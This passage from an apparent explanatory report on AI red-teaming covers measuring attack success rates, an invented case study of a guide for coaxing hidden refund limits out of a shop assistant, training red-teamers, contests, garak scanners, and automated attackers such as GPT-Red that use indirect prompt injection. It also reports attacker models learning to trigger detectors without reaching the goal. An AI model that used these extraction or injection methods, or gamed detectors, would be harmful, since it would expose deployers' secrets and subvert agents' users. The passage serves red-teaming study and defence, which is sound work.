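| 4 | 46.0% | 19.5% | 36% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 3.0% | 4% |

The tool and the experts never scored the same conversation for the same thing. The tool checked for code with weaknesses, which an assistant can write by accident in reply to an innocent request. The experts checked for help with an attack, and only in conversations where the tool had found nothing. Horal and colleagues call the human evaluation stricter, but the table doesn't record disagreements between the tool and the experts, and it can't show how often either was wrong.

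It does show that "attack success" combined two faults that don't vary together. Assistant 2 was the safest of the five by the tool's count and the second worst by the experts'. The experts found nothing to object to in Assistant 1's responses, yet the attackers won 30% of their conversations with it. A single combined rate is a poor guide both for a company worried about its own programmers' mistakes, which would want the first column, and for one worried about helping criminals, which would want the experts' findings.

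Expert judging also left a gap between the criterion and what was scored. Reading every piece of code to decide whether it was malicious would have been slow and prone to error, so Sahai and colleagues told the experts to concentrate on what the attacker had asked for. If the request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, the attack counted as a success, even if the code was harmless.

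### What to ask for, and when not to ask

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for teams that want comparable rates. Teams should define what they are measuring, choose quantities whose comparison would support the claim they want to make, check that complying with each request would meet the success criterion, and report the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack method, with a correction where the error rates differ a lot.

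The shop could send its two suppliers a short letter asking how many tries the attackers had per goal and whether one success was enough. It would also ask for the list of goals, to compare with its own rules, and for a few hundred replies from each assistant, including some the judge had marked as failures. Two employees would then label the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the suppliers kept every reply with its verdict, they could recount their results under a common rule. If they kept only the totals, they would probably have to repeat the tests, as Chouldechova and colleagues had to do for their paper.

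Much red teaming doesn't need all this work. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to exercises that produce rates to be compared. Many exercises are meant to find out whether a system can fail in a particular way, or to discover new kinds of failure, and one well-documented example is enough for that. A rate for new kinds of failure would also be hard to define, because it requires a list of goals drawn up in advance, and a new kind of failure wouldn't be on the list. When the red team in OWASP's guide found a Japanese car maker's chatbot giving English speakers another country's alcohol limit, the company needed to know that this happened and in which languages, but it didn't need a rate.

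## Design-based research as a way to build and test a method

A team that can measure success rates properly can use them to test both chatbots and guides for red-teamers. Suppose the shop's tester and the colleague write a four-page guide for newcomers based on what they have learned. The first version will almost certainly have flaws. A single test at the end might show that newcomers do badly, but not which page to rewrite.

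Education researchers had the same difficulty with new ways of teaching. They responded with *design-based research*, in which researchers develop a practice through repeated trials in real settings while testing the theory behind it.

### From the laboratory to the classroom

Two articles published in 1992, one by the psychologist Ann Brown and the other by Allan Collins, introduced the approach under the name "design experiments". (Allan Collins is not the Harry Collins who studied the laser builders.) In *Design Experiments*, Brown (1992) recalls training as a learning theorist who worked with "subjects" (rats, children and university students) in strictly controlled laboratories. She had since moved into inner-city classrooms, where she was trying to change how whole classes worked and could not easily use her old methods. Both Brown and Collins took engineering as their model. Aeronautical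 engineers test how different designs affect lift and drag, and Collins wanted researchers to study classrooms in a similar way.

Collins, Joseph and Bielaczyc (2004), in *Design Research*, list what laboratory experiments leave out. In the laboratory, the learner usually works alone, without interruptions, on standard material, and the experimenter follows a fixed procedure and measures one thing, such as how many items the learner recalls. In a classroom, pupils distract and help one another, and teachers improvise. It also matters whether pupils still want to learn after the course.

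Brown and a colleague developed a way of teaching reading in which children question, clarify and summarise a text and predict what comes next. It produced very large gains with individual children in the laboratory and large gains with groups in classrooms. But the groups' discussions never went very deep, because the children kept to the text in front of them. The laboratory test measured reading comprehension, so it could not have revealed this problem.

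Teachers also change a design when they use it, since no lesson plan covers everything. Brown and her collaborator Joseph Campione used the term "lethal mutation" for a change that defeats the design's purpose.

By 2003 the approach had its present name and a group of ten researchers to promote it. The Design-Based Research Collective (2003), in *Design-Based Research*, describes work with four main parts:

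- a *design*, such as a course, a piece of software or a guide, together with the activities it should lead to
- a *theory* of why those activities should help people learn
- *repeated trials* in real settings, with analysis and redesign after each one
- *design principles* that other people can use, which explain what to do, in what circumstances and why.

Design-based researchers go through cycles of trial and redesign, as does a company that tests a product on its customers. The company can stop once the product sells, but the researchers want to know why the design works so that others can adapt it. Hoadley and Campos (2022) write in *Design-based research* that adaptation is always necessary because no two situations are identical.

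### Three phases of a classroom design

Brown and Campione's main project, *Fostering a Community of Learners*, grew out of the shallow reading discussions. They wanted pupils to bring knowledge from several sources, so they had the pupils do research. In the first phase, in three classrooms in Urbana, Illinois, small groups each studied one aspect of how living things adapt, such as camouflage. The pupils then formed new groups, each with one member from every topic, and wrote a booklet together. Brown and Campione had hoped for deeper understanding, but they also found that the pupils had begun to value one another's expertise, and they made this part of the theory.

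However, the pupils' work contained many biological mistakes. Most of their ideas about evolution were Lamarckian, meaning that they thought animals pass on traits acquired during life. In the second phase, in California, Brown and Campione therefore added laboratory activities, web research, email contact with biologists, and introductory lessons by a teacher or outside expert. One class used these resources to investigate whether mosquitoes can transmit AIDS, a question none of the adults in the room could answer. The laboratory activities did not fit well with the rest of the research, so Brown and Campione dropped them.

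The third phase ran from second to eighth grade at a school in Oakland, where pupils returned to related topics in more depth as they got older. The pupils proposed the last change, after pointing out that groups shared their findings only at the end. They suggested sessions in which each group would present unfinished work to the whole class. These sessions sometimes led a group to take its work in a new direction.

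Brown reported significant improvements in reading, writing, subject knowledge and computer skills, and she also collected test scores from control pupils. Collins and colleagues describe the project without giving the size of the gains. They record which problem led to which change, which helps anyone adapting the design, but readers can't tell from this record how much each change contributed. Brown also collected far more data than she could analyse, and wrote that the team had "no room to store all the data, let alone time to score it".

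### Conjecture maps

A project like this involves so many ideas that its designers can lose track of which one they are testing. *Conjecture Mapping* (Sandoval, 2014) proposes drawing the ideas as a map before the trial starts. The map begins with a general idea about how people learn something, followed by the design features that put it into practice: the materials, the tasks, people's roles and the ways they should talk to one another. These features should produce certain activities, which Sandoval calls *mediating processes*, and the activities should produce the outcomes.

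A design produces its outcome indirectly, which is why the middle step is needed. For example, an aeroplane flies only if its design generates enough lift. Sandoval therefore separates two kinds of claim. A *design conjecture* has the form "if people use these materials in this way, this activity will occur". A *theoretical conjecture* has the form "if this activity occurs, it will lead to this outcome". Researchers have to watch people work or examine what they produce to test the first, and must also measure the outcome to test the second.

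Separating the two claims makes a failure easier to interpret:

| | The outcome improves | The outcome does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| The activity occurs | Both conjectures survive | The theory is probably wrong, unless the measure is |
| The activity does not occur | Something else caused the improvement | The design failed, and the trial did not test the theory |

Sandoval's own example is a project to teach primary-school children to argue scientifically. The team expected that lessons on how we know things, followed by group experiments, would lead children to support their claims with data and demand reasons from one another. The team was least sure of this first link and had no good measure of the outcome yet, so it began by studying recordings of two teachers' classes. The children argued more productively where class discussion aimed at consensus. The original map did not include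 such discussion norms, so the team added them, along with an unforeseen kind of argument about what makes an experiment sound. The revision took about a year, during which the team also developed its outcome measures.

With only two teachers, something other than the norms may have caused the difference, such as the children in one class getting on better. But the comparison gave the team a specific idea to build into the next version and test.

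### An illustration: a red-teaming guide over three cycles

The following example is invented, including all its results. The shop's two testers write a guide based on the cue from an expert interview. An assistant that refuses to state a secret rule may still act on it, so the guide tells newcomers to ask pairs of ordinary questions that differ in one detail, compare the answers, and follow up any difference. In a conjecture map, the guide is the design, noticing and following up differences is the activity, and learning the true refund limit is the outcome.

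Before each trial, the authors write down what they expect and what would prove them wrong.

| Cycle | Conjecture | Measure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert team, shop's assistant | The guide describes how experienced testers find the limit | Transcripts from four testers, ten conversations each before reading the guide and ten after | Before reading it, they get most of their leaks by other routes |
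| 2. Newcomers, same assistant | Newcomers with the guide will follow up differences, and doing so will produce leaks | Transcripts from twelve newcomers, ten conversations each | They ignore most differences, or following them up produces no more leaks than ignoring them |
| 3. Another organisation, unseen assistant | The guide works elsewhere without its authors' help | Twenty newcomers, ten conversations each, half with the guide and half with the organisation's own checklist | Those with the guide learn the secret no more often |

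In the first cycle, the experienced testers get the limit in 14 of 40 conversations before they read the guide. Ten of the 14 leaks come after they follow up a difference, which is consistent with the conjecture. They do about as well after reading the guide, with 15 leaks, as expected of people who already knew the approach. But they keep asking how long to pursue a difference that does not reappear, so the researchers add a rule to repeat the pair five times before giving up.

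The second cycle looks like a failure, with only 12 leaks in 120 conversations. The transcripts show that the newcomers seldom followed up when the assistant's answers differed. They asked paired questions in 108 conversations and got differing answers in 60, but followed up in only 15 of those. They got the limit in 6 of those 15 conversations (40%), compared with 3 of the 45 in which they ignored the difference (7%). The other 3 leaks came from the remaining 60 conversations.

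So the design conjecture has failed, but the theoretical one still looks plausible. The newcomers followed the guide's instructions but didn't notice what they were supposed to look for. If the authors had known only the overall rate of 10%, they might have thrown the guide away. Instead, they replace a paragraph of advice with an exercise in which newcomers mark the important differences in twenty pairs of saved replies and then check their answers. Twelve new people try the revised guide. They follow up 42 of 60 differences, and the total number of leaks rises from 12 to 21.

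Another explanation for the 40% and the 7% is that sharper newcomers may notice more differences and also be better at everything else. The same randomised test that an interviewer would use to check an expert's cue can show whether this is true.

In the third cycle, a hotel chain tests its booking assistant, whose hidden instructions include the largest discount that staff may offer. The people who wrote the guide have never seen the assistant and do not answer questions. The ten newcomers with the guide learn the figure in 5 of 100 conversations, and the ten with the hotel's checklist learn it in 6, so the conjecture fails. This time the newcomers with the guide have almost nothing to notice, because the assistant's answers differ in only 6 of their 100 conversations. The assistant passes every discount request to staff, whatever the amount, so it never acts on the hidden figure.

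On the first page, the authors add the condition that the approach suits assistants that apply the secret rule themselves, and a short check for whether an assistant does so. They now have a design principle with a reason and a limit. However, they thought of the limit after seeing the hotel's results, so those results cannot also count as evidence for it. They need to test it on another unseen assistant that does apply its secret rule. Without that test, they could explain away every failure by adding another condition.

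### Many changes and no control group

The second trial with newcomers replaced some advice with an exercise, but it also used different people, and the second twelve may simply have been better. Classroom projects have this problem on a much larger scale. The Design-Based Research Collective estimates that a four-week course may involve hundreds or thousands of decisions, and concedes that exact replication is largely impossible. Hoadley and Campos accept that causal claims must stay tentative until further cycles rule out other explanations.

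A fixed copy of the target reduces the problem for red-teamers, but differences between people remain. The best remedy is a controlled trial once the guide is stable. The researchers would freeze the text, recruit newcomers, and randomly give half of them the guide and the other half an ordinary list of techniques that takes as long to study. Everyone would attack the same assistants, none of which the researchers had used while writing the guide.

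Such a trial needs more people than the cycles did. Suppose newcomers' individual success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the authors want an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 15 points at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 15)² ≈ 28 people.

The calculation counts people because ten conversations by one tester are not ten independent tests of the guide. The twenty newcomers at the hotel chain were therefore too few to rule out a useful gain, although their transcripts provided a good explanation of why the guide failed there.

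The Collective doubts that randomised trials are always the right goal, partly because a trial may lead researchers to reject a promising design too early. That would probably have happened to this guide if it had been tested in a trial after the first group of newcomers. This worry is much weaker once the guide has stopped changing. In one project on how pupils use diagrams of scientific concepts, education researchers alternated between classroom studies and controlled experiments to find out which features mattered.

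Some critics go further and argue that one study cannot both evaluate a design and test a theory. Sandoval largely agrees, but replies that design-based research is a series of studies, some of which test the design and others the theory. This reply is convincing only if somebody carries out the later studies.

### Designers who judge their own work

The people who run the trials usually want the design to succeed. The Collective describes them as both "advocate and critic". Brown worried that she might distort her data by choosing the episodes that proved her point. She cited Frederic Bartlett, who had somewhat misrepresented the results of his experiments on how memories of a text change over time.

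Hoadley and Campos defend the designers' involvement because designers know what each feature was for and can tell when people are not using it as intended. That is a good reason for the guide's writers to read the transcripts after a failure, but not for them to count the successes. Instead, two people who have not seen the guide can mark which differences the newcomers followed up, and the shop can check each leaked figure against the true limit.

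Designers can also step back from the teaching. Diana Joseph, who co-wrote *Design Research*, ran a video-making club for schoolchildren as a design experiment starting in 1996. At first she did both the teaching and the research. In the third phase, she worked with another teacher, which separated the curriculum from her own way of teaching it. The hotel trial served the same purpose, since the authors were not there to help a confused reader.

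Participants may also improve just because somebody is paying attention to them. In the Hawthorne experiments, factory workers' output rose both when the investigators increased the lighting and when they reduced it. Brown replied that her pupils had improved in the specific ways her design predicted. One way to test the guide for this effect is to give newcomers a second goal that it does not help with, such as getting the assistant to insult a customer. If they improve equally at both goals, the guide's content is probably not the cause.

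### Success that depends on the site

A guide may work at the shop because of something its authors didn't think to mention, such as a patient manager or a colleague at the next desk. Dede (2005), in *The Growing Utilization of Design-Based Research*, distinguishes a design from its "conditions for success". Antibiotics are a powerful design, but they do little for a patient who takes all the pills at once. Dede thinks these conditions are far more complicated in education than in medicine and often include how well teachers are prepared.

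When a condition is missing, Dede sees three choices: change the design so that it no longer needs the condition, make the missing preparation part of the design, or give up. Adding the exercise to the guide was an example of the second choice. An example of the first would have been writing software that puts the two replies side by side and highlights the differences.

Some local changes are harmless. The Collective describes a course in which pupils built fishing rods and had to understand why the rods worked. Several teachers balanced these two aims differently and reached similar results. An observer can tell a useful adaptation from a lethal mutation only by knowing which activity the design depends on. A hotel may lose nothing by translating the guide and changing all its examples, but it will probably lose most of the benefit if it shortens the guide by cutting the practice exercise.

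Wozniak observes in *Conjecture mapping to optimize the educational design research process* that reports of design-based research tend to cover a single round, with no further research on whether the results hold elsewhere. Brown wanted three stages, in which designers first show that a design can work with plenty of support, then try it at chosen sites with less, and finally see whether it still works in widespread use with very little. The three cycles of the red-teaming guide reach only the second stage.

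Sandoval argues that a team learns more from choosing a small next site that differs in some important way than from simply choosing a larger one. This suits red-teaming, where testers could try the guide on a bank's assistant, an assistant that works in another language, and one that can look things up before it answers.

A new version of a model is also a kind of new site, and it may arrive before the team has finished studying the old one. Joseph's three phases took six years. Red-teaming cycles can be much shorter, since 120 twenty-minute conversations take 40 hours, but a guide that teaches particular wordings would still be out of date by the third cycle. Hoadley and Campos describe a similar problem in research on whether computer-based multimedia helps people learn. The results were inconsistent, partly because the technology and its users kept changing, and researchers made progress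 when they instead studied how people process words and pictures. By the same reasoning, a project on how newcomers learn to notice differences between replies should stay useful longer than one on which attack works best this month.

### From trials to conclusions

The education researcher Anthony Kelly objected in 2004 that design-based research has no "argumentative grammar", meaning an agreed logic connecting how researchers collect data to the conclusions they may draw. A randomised trial has such a logic because chance decides who gets the treatment, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would normally produce is evidence that the treatment caused it. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can check whether the researchers assigned people at random. Design-based research has no comparable rule for deciding whether three cycles and two revisions justify a design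 principle. Sandoval lists Dede among those who complained around the same time about a lack of rigour or clear standards, though Dede was recommending the method a year later.

Sandoval offers conjecture maps as a partial answer. With a map, readers can check whether the researchers named the activity in advance, observed it, traced it to the design and connected it to the outcome. For the red-teaming guide, the second cycle passes most of these checks, but in the third cycle the activity had almost no chance to occur.

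But a map is weaker than random assignment because it shows what the researchers predicted without ruling out other causes. Sandoval admits that following such rules guarantees neither rigour nor quality. Maps also lack a good way to show how sites differ. Other researchers have suggested different rules, including Cole, Engestrom and colleagues in *Toward an argumentative grammar for socio-cultural/cultural-historical activity approaches to design research*, and the field has not settled on one argumentative grammar.

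The defenders are not very independent either, since Sandoval, Joseph and Hoadley all belonged to the Collective. Kelly's objection is largely right about causal claims. A team needs a controlled trial to claim that its guide improves newcomers' results by 15 points, but the transcripts are enough to show that newcomers overlooked most of the differences in front of them.

### What each tradition can establish

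Reflective practice, expertise research and design-based research answer different questions about the same twenty-minute conversation.

| Tradition | In the refund case | What it can establish | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective practice | The tester logs forecasts and retests surprises | Whether one tester's explanation holds up on one target | Whether anyone else could use it |
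| Expertise research | An interviewer finds the cue, and the tester's forecasts are scored | Whose judgement beats chance, and which cues it may rest on | Whether newcomers can learn the cue from a text |
| Design-based research | Newcomers use successive versions of a guide | Whether people can use the guide in particular settings, and where it breaks down | How much of any improvement the guide caused |

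Design-based research overlaps with reflective practice. Hoadley and Campos regard building and testing a design as a form of reflection in Schön's sense, and the guide's writers record what they expect before each cycle, much as a tester does in a log. But the writers are testing a text that other people have to use, and the newcomers' transcripts show where it leaves something out.

Design-based research also depends on the other two for its starting material. If the tester's cue had been a coincidence, the researchers could have spent months perfecting a guide to something that does not work. They would have found out in the second cycle at the latest, when following up a difference produced no more leaks than ignoring it, but a few hours of scored forecasts and repeat conversations would have revealed the problem sooner and with much less work.

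The effort required also affects who should use design-based research. The shop has one assistant and two testers, so it can fix the leak, keep the log and stop there. A consultancy that trains fifty newcomers a year is already running something like the second cycle with every intake. It only has to save the transcripts, write down beforehand what would count as failure, and change the course between intakes.

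## Passing the skill to other people and to software

A newcomer who has read the guide still has to learn which differences between two replies are worth following up. The Glasgow physicists had a similar problem with their sapphire crystals and needed two visits from a Russian colleague to solve it. A red team can likewise have newcomers work beside an expert. It can also put part of the expert's knowledge into software that attacks the target by itself.

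### Learning beside an expert

An apprentice tailor can learn a lot by watching the master's hands, but an apprentice red-teamer who watches somebody type sees very little of what matters. In 1989 Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman described how to teach subjects such as reading and mathematics, where most of the skilled work also happens in the head. They called the approach *cognitive apprenticeship*. Its six methods might look like this at the shop:

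- *modelling*: the tester attacks a practice assistant while saying aloud what they notice and expect
- *coaching*: the newcomer attacks it while the tester watches and gives hints
- *scaffolding*: the tester does part of the task, perhaps by marking replies worth comparing, and helps less as the newcomer improves
- *articulation*: the newcomer explains why they chose each message
- *reflection*: the newcomer compares their transcript with the tester's
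- *exploration*: the newcomer chooses their own goals and targets.

Experts who demonstrate a familiar task tend to leave out decisions, as the surgeons did. One of the teachers in the 1989 account, the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld, avoided this by inviting students to bring him problems he had not seen before, so they could watch him try ideas that failed. If the tester repeated the refund attack from memory, newcomers would see only two well-chosen questions and a correct answer. If the tester attacked an unfamiliar assistant instead, they would also see the failed attempts and hear why the tester gave up on each one.

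In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger focus more on the group than on the teacher. They argue that people learn a trade by joining a *community of practice*, a group that shares the work and ways of talking about it. Newcomers begin with small but real tasks and gradually take on harder ones. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, sewed on buttons and hemmed cuffs before they cut any cloth. A bad hem is easy to unpick, and by the time apprentices started cutting, they knew how a finished garment should look.

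But newcomers learn much less if they can't see the skilled work. Lave and Wenger also describe apprentice butchers in supermarkets who ran a wrapping machine where they could not watch the experienced butchers cut meat. A new red-teamer who spends months labelling isolated replies as harmful or harmless is in much the same position. They would probably learn more from labelling whole conversations and then hearing the testers explain each change of approach.

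A community also keeps its members up to date. Attacks stopped working from week to week during the study by Inie and colleagues, so a newcomer with last year's guide needs someone to point out which examples are obsolete.

### Has anyone tested the teaching?

Both theories come from other kinds of work, and very few studies have directly tested teaching people to red-team. The closest is a 2024 paper by Dominique, Piorkowski and colleagues on prompt templates, which are partly written messages with blanks for the tester to fill in. According to Ren and colleagues, it shows that templates can make up for gaps in non-experts' knowledge and improve their performance. Ren and colleagues summarize the paper in one sentence and don't give the size of the improvement.

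Testers may perform better with a template without having learned anything, although the improvement is still useful to their employer. To find out whether they had learned, a researcher would have to take the templates away and give them a new target. If their results fell back to their original level, the employer should keep supplying templates but not describe this as training.

*DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025), which shares two authors with the template paper, describes a half-day tutorial for researchers. It sets aside 90 minutes for lectures on risks and attack strategies, an hour for practice and half an hour for what red teaming cannot fix. In the practice hour, participants attack chatbots in pairs, first without restrictions and then looking for a particular risk, before moving into larger groups. After each round, everyone discusses which techniques worked. Participants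 switch between attacking and discussion about every 15 minutes, partly to limit fatigue from reading unpleasant material.

This format includes some articulation and reflection, and pairing lets a beginner watch somebody else work. Nagireddy and colleagues report that "crowd engagement was the highlight" of two earlier sessions, but people can enjoy a session without getting better. To measure learning, they could have each pair attack one practice assistant before the tutorial and a different one afterwards. Half the pairs would attack the assistants in the opposite order, so that a difference in the assistants' difficulty would not be mistaken for improvement.

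Beginners can also work alone from a written course. Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety* is by someone who built a red team at Google and taught "Red Teaming 101" at Cornell Tech. It has six steps: define the harms, invent personas for testing, build a library of prompts, explore, sort the successful attacks by type of failure, and run a refined attack. A teacher could easily check a list of harms or a library of prompts, but exploring, the step at which the refund tester noticed two odd answers, is much harder to check. The guide calls red teaming a creative exercise.

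### Contests and alliances

Many people now learn by competing. Gray Swan, the security company whose instructions appeared in the framing experiment, has run a public red-teaming platform called Arena since September 2024 and relaunched it in October 2026 with a contest offering $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new version offers beginners' challenges between contests, training certificates, and a way for the best performers to join paid tests of real systems. In Lave and Wenger's terms, this is a route from the edge of the community towards its centre.

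Entering the field this way has become harder. The most successful attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking chatbots. Contestants now attack *agents*, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web. They often use *indirect prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a web page or other material that the agent will read. Setting up such an attack takes more technical knowledge than chatting. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. The Arena's Discord channel still has about 15,000 members, but the company has had to work to keep them involved.

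Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become "pretty competent without years and years of experience". That may be true, but Gray Swan needs recruits and has an interest in saying so. The platform must have records of thousands of beginners, which could show whether people who complete the training challenges later do better on unfamiliar ones. The comparison would need to account for motivation, because people who finish a course are usually keener than those who drop out. Without such a comparison, a certificate shows only that someone solved certain challenges, though that may be enough for an employer.

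A contest gives contestants goals, practice and fast feedback. They have little reason to explain their methods while the prize is still open, though they may do so afterwards. An organiser who wanted to spread the skill could pay part of the prize only after the winner had written up their method and another contestant had used the write-up successfully.

Microsoft took a different approach in July 2026, when it announced an External Red Team Alliance. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the alliance's two parts: gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and a network of outside specialists who will join the company's own exercises where it lacks knowledge of a language, culture or technical field. The laboratories can spend the money as they like. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius,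 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the gifts totaled $450,000.

The gifts support research, and any training of red-teamers is up to the laboratories. The network of specialists is closer to an apprenticeship, and both sides could learn from it. An expert in Tamil might learn how to attack a model, while Microsoft's testers learn which replies would offend a Tamil speaker. This depends on the two working together, because neither will learn much about the other's work if the specialist only sends in a list of offensive phrases. Neither Microsoft nor Gray Swan appears to have published any measure of what participants learn.

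### Skilled testers in unhelpful organisations

People who learn to red-team may find that their employer does not want the results. Ren and colleagues studied this problem through 17 interviews in China with people at technology companies, universities, outside testing firms and government projects. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes.

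Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a missed deadline. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise the boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got an AI weather service to produce fake disaster reports, which amused managers, who considered using them for publicity. When the team then showed it could pause the sensors supplying the system, which the defenders could not prevent, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Ren and colleagues call this *organisational resistance*.

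Other organisations welcomed red teaming but expected little from it. An engineer at an online retailer said that the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant with safety rules. Testers of one government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether the chatbot would repeat them. On a social media company's four-person team, each member watched a different set of keywords, and the team discussed nothing else. Like the apprentices at the wrapping machine, these testers get little chance to learn how to find a new fault, because their work is checking words against a list.

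Teams also had too few experienced people to train others. In one project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior defending engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who had no experienced colleague to watch. Some people left because of the material they had to read and view. At one company, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or resigned, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. When people leave, the team loses any knowledge they haven't recorded, so better support would also help it keep its skill.

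A team's shared knowledge could also limit its testing. One interviewee thought that red-teamers who knew how colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults where its developers expected them. Another's manager told testers to use their imagination, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. That assumption is risky because many known weaknesses have no reliable fix. It also makes documentation seem pointless, since it implies that attacks stop working once they are written down. A team can avoid the problem by having software repeat the documented attacks while people look for new ones.

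These are individual accounts from a small sample, recruited partly through the interviewees' own contacts, so they cannot show how common the problems are. Still, they suggest that before paying for a course, an organization should check whether it acts on its testers' findings. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when findings are easier to act on. Testers who see a fault fixed also learn which findings mattered, which they are unlikely to learn if they are told to "let the other side win".

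### What a scanner keeps

Software can repeat a documented attack many times, and it remains available when staff leave. *garak* is a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that anyone can run on a language model. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends it to developers who have just built a chatbot and want to run a first test on their own hardware. Inie and Derczynski, who helped write *garak*, had also interviewed the early jailbreakers.

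*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) explains the two main parts of a scanner. A *probe* sends messages meant to produce a particular kind of bad behaviour, and many probes contain prompts already known to work. A *detector* then examines the reply for signs of that behaviour, often by searching for patterns in the text. Anyone who runs the same version with the same settings sends the same messages and judges the replies by the same rule. The target's replies will still vary, but this avoids several of the problems that make human exercises hard to compare.

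The shop could write its own probe, with a hundred ways of asking about refunds, and a detector that looks for "£80". It could run both every night and learn by morning whether the latest update had reopened the leak. But the scanner would only repeat the attack that the tester found, not explore as the tester did to find it. The detector would miss "eighty pounds" unless somebody had thought to include it. It would also miss the two polite answers about a small refund and a large one, because neither contains the figure.

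Padmakumar and colleagues note that garak's detectors may overlook a harmful reply in an unexpected form or mistake an unfamiliar refusal for a success. An attacker that learns from a detector can exploit these errors. When the researchers trained a model to attack a single goal and rewarded it whenever a garak detector fired, it tended to produce simpler attacks and more often found ways to trigger the detector without achieving the goal. Human contestants similarly exploited Anthropic's marking scheme.

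### Software against people

A scanner repeats old attacks, but other programs can adapt their attacks to the target. *Crucible* is an online collection of AI security challenges that users may attempt by hand or with programs they write. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the results, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the cases where they automated at least some of the work, compared with 47.6% of those where they did everything by hand. The rate was 76.9% when the work was purely automated and 63.1% when it was partly manual.

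This is weaker evidence for automation than it seems. Only 3 to 5% of users automated anything, and people who can write an attack program probably know more about security than those who can't. They may also have chosen to automate the challenges best suited to automation. Users may have combined methods when a challenge was hard, so the lower rate for mixed work doesn't show that human involvement made the software less effective. A fair test would assign the method at random.

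Equal effort is also hard to define. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that software often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than people. Giving both the same number of attempts would remove one of the software's main advantages, while giving both an hour would heavily favour the software. If the shop expects attacks from bored customers, it should measure effort in messages, but if it fears criminals with a budget, it should probably measure effort in money spent.

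The strongest evidence that software can do a red-teamer's job comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to attack other models, mainly by indirect prompt injection. In each round of training, the attacker receives a goal, such as getting an agent to delete a folder, and one place to put its attack, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defending model, read the results and revise the drafts before submitting a final version. The attacker gets a reward if the attack works and obeys the rules, and the defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both models then learn from the result. Because the attacker faces many different defenders, it can't rely on one defender's quirks.

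Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people had attacked AI agents. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did better when it could test and revise its drafts. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the humans, even though the contest's goals and settings differed from those in its training. GPT-Red also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and on a real vending machine run by AI.

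One of their smaller experiments gave an attacking model a fixed number of tries against a defender. In one version every try was independent, and in the other the attacker could read each response before writing the next attack. Reading the responses led to more successes, and the advantage grew with the number of tries. Adjusting to a reply was the part of the refund conversation that the original notes left out, so software can now do at least some of what testers call intuition.

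The comparison with people has limits. The attacker beat most contest entrants, but this doesn't show that it could beat the best. OpenAI also built the attacker, trained its next model against it and reported the results itself. Still, the transfer to unfamiliar scenarios is impressive, and no study of human training has shown anything similar.

A much smaller project had less success with new goals. Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker from a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single good graphics card. They described each goal in ordinary language and had a larger model suggest examples, disguises and a marking scheme. They tested the attacker on goals it had trained on and on goals kept out of its training.

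| Goals | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 33.9% | 85.0% |
| New | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Training added 51 percentage points on familiar goals but only 8.5 on new ones. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because a language model judged the results on familiar goals and garak's detectors judged those on new ones. Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the new goals, although the researchers had not picked it as the best on familiar ones. So a team that chooses its attacker by results on familiar goals may pick the wrong one for new goals, and a team hiring people could make the same mistake.

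The trained attacker's successful attacks were also slightly less varied than the untrained model's. On some new goals, neither version ever succeeded, because the larger model had changed the goal while expanding it into instructions. People make the same mistake when they brief a colleague. Here, it meant that the instructions didn't match what the detector tested for.

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) packaged a range of attack methods as reusable "skills" for an AI agent and found that no single skill was best on every target.

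### Will people still be needed?

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) predict that people will become less effective attackers as models improve. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using four automated methods modelled on human tactics. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that those models would not refuse to take part. More capable attackers succeeded more often, in nearly direct proportion to their scores on a broad exam. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

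They extended this pattern to people by treating a human red-teamer as an attacker that scores about 90% on the same exam. This is the weakest step. The exam tests academic knowledge, and the Melbourne lawyer's success did not come from knowing more chemistry than the chatbot. Exam results in subjects such as psychology predicted attacking success better than results in science and engineering, which suggests that an overall score misses part of what makes an attacker successful. Several early Llama models resisted attack much better than expected from their scores, so safety training can matter as much as capability. A human tester can also use the strongest available model as an assistant.

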